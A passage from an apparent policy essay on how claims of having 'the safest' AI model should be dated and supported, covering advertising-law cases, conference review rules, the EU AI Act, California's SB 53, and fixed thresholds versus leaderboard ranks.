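The advertising industry's watchdog gives more direct guidance on dates. The National Advertising Division's *NAD Declines to Rely on Crowd-Sourced Data to Support T-Mobile's 'Fastest Claim'* (2017) tells advertisers to re-examine comparative claims regularly and make sure the data behind them is current. T-Mobile had called its network the fastest, based on speed tests that people ran on their own phones. The data came from the month after its rival Verizon introduced unlimited plans, when Verizon's heaviest users may have noticed slower speeds and tested them more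 often. The watchdog thought this might have biased the results and recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim. Such recommendations aren't findings of wrongdoing, but T-Mobile agreed to comply.

The FTC has already applied its evidence rule to the accuracy of an AI product. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text for general use but had trained it almost entirely on academic writing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* reports that the tool was about 53% accurate on other writing. The final order of 28 August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. A safety score has the same weakness if a developer applies it to uses that the test didn't cover.

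A large dataset doesn't guarantee that a claim is supported. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes a case in which SafelyYou, which sells AI for detecting falls, submitted an analysis of more than 143,000 falls. The National Advertising Division still found that several of the company's claims lacked support or needed changes.

Competitors may act sooner than regulators. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 FTC actions over deceptive AI claims, and notes that a company can sue a rival under the Lanham Act without waiting for the FTC. A developer that lost a sale to "the safest model" would have an obvious reason to sue, and a court can halt the advertising before trial. Most of the FTC actions concern products that didn't work as advertised or contained no AI, so they don't show how a court would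 treat a claim based on an outdated first-place ranking.

### What reviewers should ask for

Peer review takes longer than most reigns at the top of a safety leaderboard. For the 2025 NeurIPS conference, full papers were due on 15 May and decisions came out on 18 September, 18 weeks later. The median reign is seven weeks, so a model that took first place on the submission date would have had about a 17% chance of still being first on the decision date.

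The main AI conferences allow for this by treating very recent papers as concurrent work. In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a submission over its comparison with papers that appeared online after 1 March, though it still expected authors to discuss those papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) uses a window of three months before the deadline. ICLR's reviewer guide has used four months, counted from publication at a peer-reviewed venue. At the same rate of turnover, the chance that a leader loses first place within the window is about 65% for NeurIPS, 72% for ACL and 82% for ICLR.

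These rules excuse a missing comparison, but a claim to first place can still be false. Authors who haven't tested the newest model can report the highest score among the models listed on a given date. Reviewers can ask for that wording without requiring new experiments.

The conferences don't require a first place either. Under ICLR's guide, a lack of state-of-the-art results isn't by itself a reason to reject a paper. ACL Rolling Review's guidelines also warn reviewers against rejecting a paper on that basis, since it may contribute something else, such as a method that is more efficient or easier to interpret. A reviewer who insists on a win over the current leader also gives authors a reason to try many versions and report the one that scored best by luck.

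Reviewers can still be strict about older models. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* didn't compare its system with Skywork's model, which had scored higher on RewardBench 2's instruction-following section and had been public for more than a year, longer than any of the conferences' windows. There may have been a good reason to leave out a different kind of reward model, but a reviewer could fairly have asked what it was.

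Reviewers should also ask for an error bar on the gap between the top two models' scores. NeurIPS already has authors state in a checklist whether they report error bars or similar information. But if both models answered the same questions, error bars on each score aren't enough to support a claim to first place. Authors usually have both sets of answers, so they can calculate the error of the gap from a paired comparison with almost no extra work.

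### "State of the art" in the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The quoted standard applies to the protocols and tools, not the model's score, so a developer may meet it even if its model comes last on a demanding test, and may fall short by relying on a weak or outdated test, even if its model comes first.

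A leaderboard can still be useful evidence about the methods. A developer can reasonably argue that a test reflects the state of the art if several independent groups use it, it still separates models, and its organisers renew the attacks. That argument would be stronger for RewardBench 2 than for the frozen first version. The developer's own position in the table is relevant if the score reveals a risk that needs attention.

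The code of practice published in July 2025 defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. That definition is also about what developers and researchers do. It leaves open how to decide what belongs at the forefront, and Eder and colleagues' three criteria would fill that gap.

The code allows one kind of comparison between models. A developer can use lighter procedures for a given risk, such as skipping independent outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know enough about how it works and what safeguards it has. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks of dangerous capability, within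 a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to increase the risk.

This is a much better comparison than a rank, because the reference stays the same when other companies enter or leave the table. A high place on CASI wouldn't satisfy it. Its weak point is the margin of error. On a test with 450 questions, two models that each score about 90% can differ by almost four points by chance. If regulators accepted any gap within that margin as negligible, a developer could pass more easily by using a smaller test. Regulators should set the largest acceptable increase in advance, then ask for a test large enough to rule out anything worse.

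### California's SB 53

As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53 doesn't depend on a rank either. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, developers must explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and what thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Each developer sets its own thresholds, so two companies could publish very different ones and both comply.

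The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A claim to have "the safest model", based on an ordinary jailbreak score, may be too general to count as a statement about catastrophic risk. A claim to have "the safest model against biological misuse" is much closer to one, and a developer making it would want to keep a record of the test, the date and the margin.

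### Fixed thresholds or relative ranks

A regulator or large buyer who wants to use test results in a rule can set a pass mark or favour the top-ranked models. Using ranks has some advantages. Nobody has to decide what score is safe enough, the standard rises as models improve, and developers have a reason to keep competing after they reach an acceptable level. If a test becomes harder, the order may stay the same even when every score falls.

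An entry can rank first with only a C+, as in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. A rule that favoured the leader would also favour a different entry each time the lead changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first on CASI in June 2026 with 93.63 and third in August with 97.40. A buyer that used only the top-ranked model would have dropped it even though its score had risen.

Any number of models can pass a threshold, and a rival's release doesn't affect those that already have. The dishwasher tablet advertisement, for example, also carried a "Best Buy February 2019" logo, which Which? gives to every product that scores above a set level. RPC reports that the ASA treated "best on test" as a comparison that readers must be able to verify. It didn't treat the logo as one, because several products could earn it, but the company still needed evidence that its product had passed.

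A threshold is only as steady as the test, though. Suppose a buyer had required a CASI score of at least 90 in the summer of 2026. Four models appeared in the top ten in every edition from May to August:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
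| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| Number of top-ten models with at least 90 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Only Haiku 4.5 would have had the same result every time. Drift would have caused Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to pass, fail twice and then pass again, so the buyer would in effect have applied a different standard each month.

The buyer could instead have used the Qwen model as an anchor, requiring other models to do at least as well on the same month's prompts. Haiku 4.5 would then have passed all four times, and GPT-5.4 Nano would have failed all four. GPT-5.4 Mini would still have switched, failing in May and August and passing in between, so using an anchor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

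Chance also matters near the threshold. On a test of 10,000 independent prompts, a score of 90 has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a model that scores 90.2 may have a true score below 90. A rule can therefore require the bottom of the model's range to be above 90, which means a score of about 90.6. Developers may also aim just above the threshold and then stop, and a threshold that nobody revises will eventually be too easy.

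The AI Act uses both a relative definition and a fixed threshold to decide which models pose systemic risk. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The relative definition adjusts as models improve, and the fixed threshold lets developers know in advance whether the duties are likely to apply. Computing power is a poor measure of safety, so the threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, not for judging whether they are safe.

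For safety scores, a fixed threshold on a fixed test version is a better basis for a rule than a rank. Such a rule would also have a published review date and use anchor models to carry the standard over to the next version. Ranks are more useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, including those at the bottom.

### The burden on small developers

The main objection to dated claims is that they burden a small laboratory more than a company with a legal department. A large rival can pay people to monitor leaderboards, repeat tests and save evidence. If regulators punished every missing detail, small developers might stop citing results, and buyers would hear even more from companies that are already well known.

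Most of the eight parts, however, take almost no effort to include. The date, test version, rank, score and gap are usually in the table, and saving a copy takes a minute. When a score is a simple pass rate, anyone citing it can calculate its standard error from just the score and the number of questions.

Repeated runs and contamination checks can be expensive. Based on figures from Android Developers, five full runs of the Android benchmark cost about $7,900 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort, but only about $50 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A small developer should be free to write "one run" or "not checked for contamination", which is accurate, though less impressive than a full set of tests. The FTC's policy already takes the cost of evidence into account.

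Organisers could remove much of the remaining work by printing a ready-made citation beside each row, with a permanent link to that edition, so that each developer doesn't have to write its own. Small developers might benefit too. They can seldom afford to enter a new model every few weeks, and a dated citation would let them keep credit for a first place after a larger company overtakes them.
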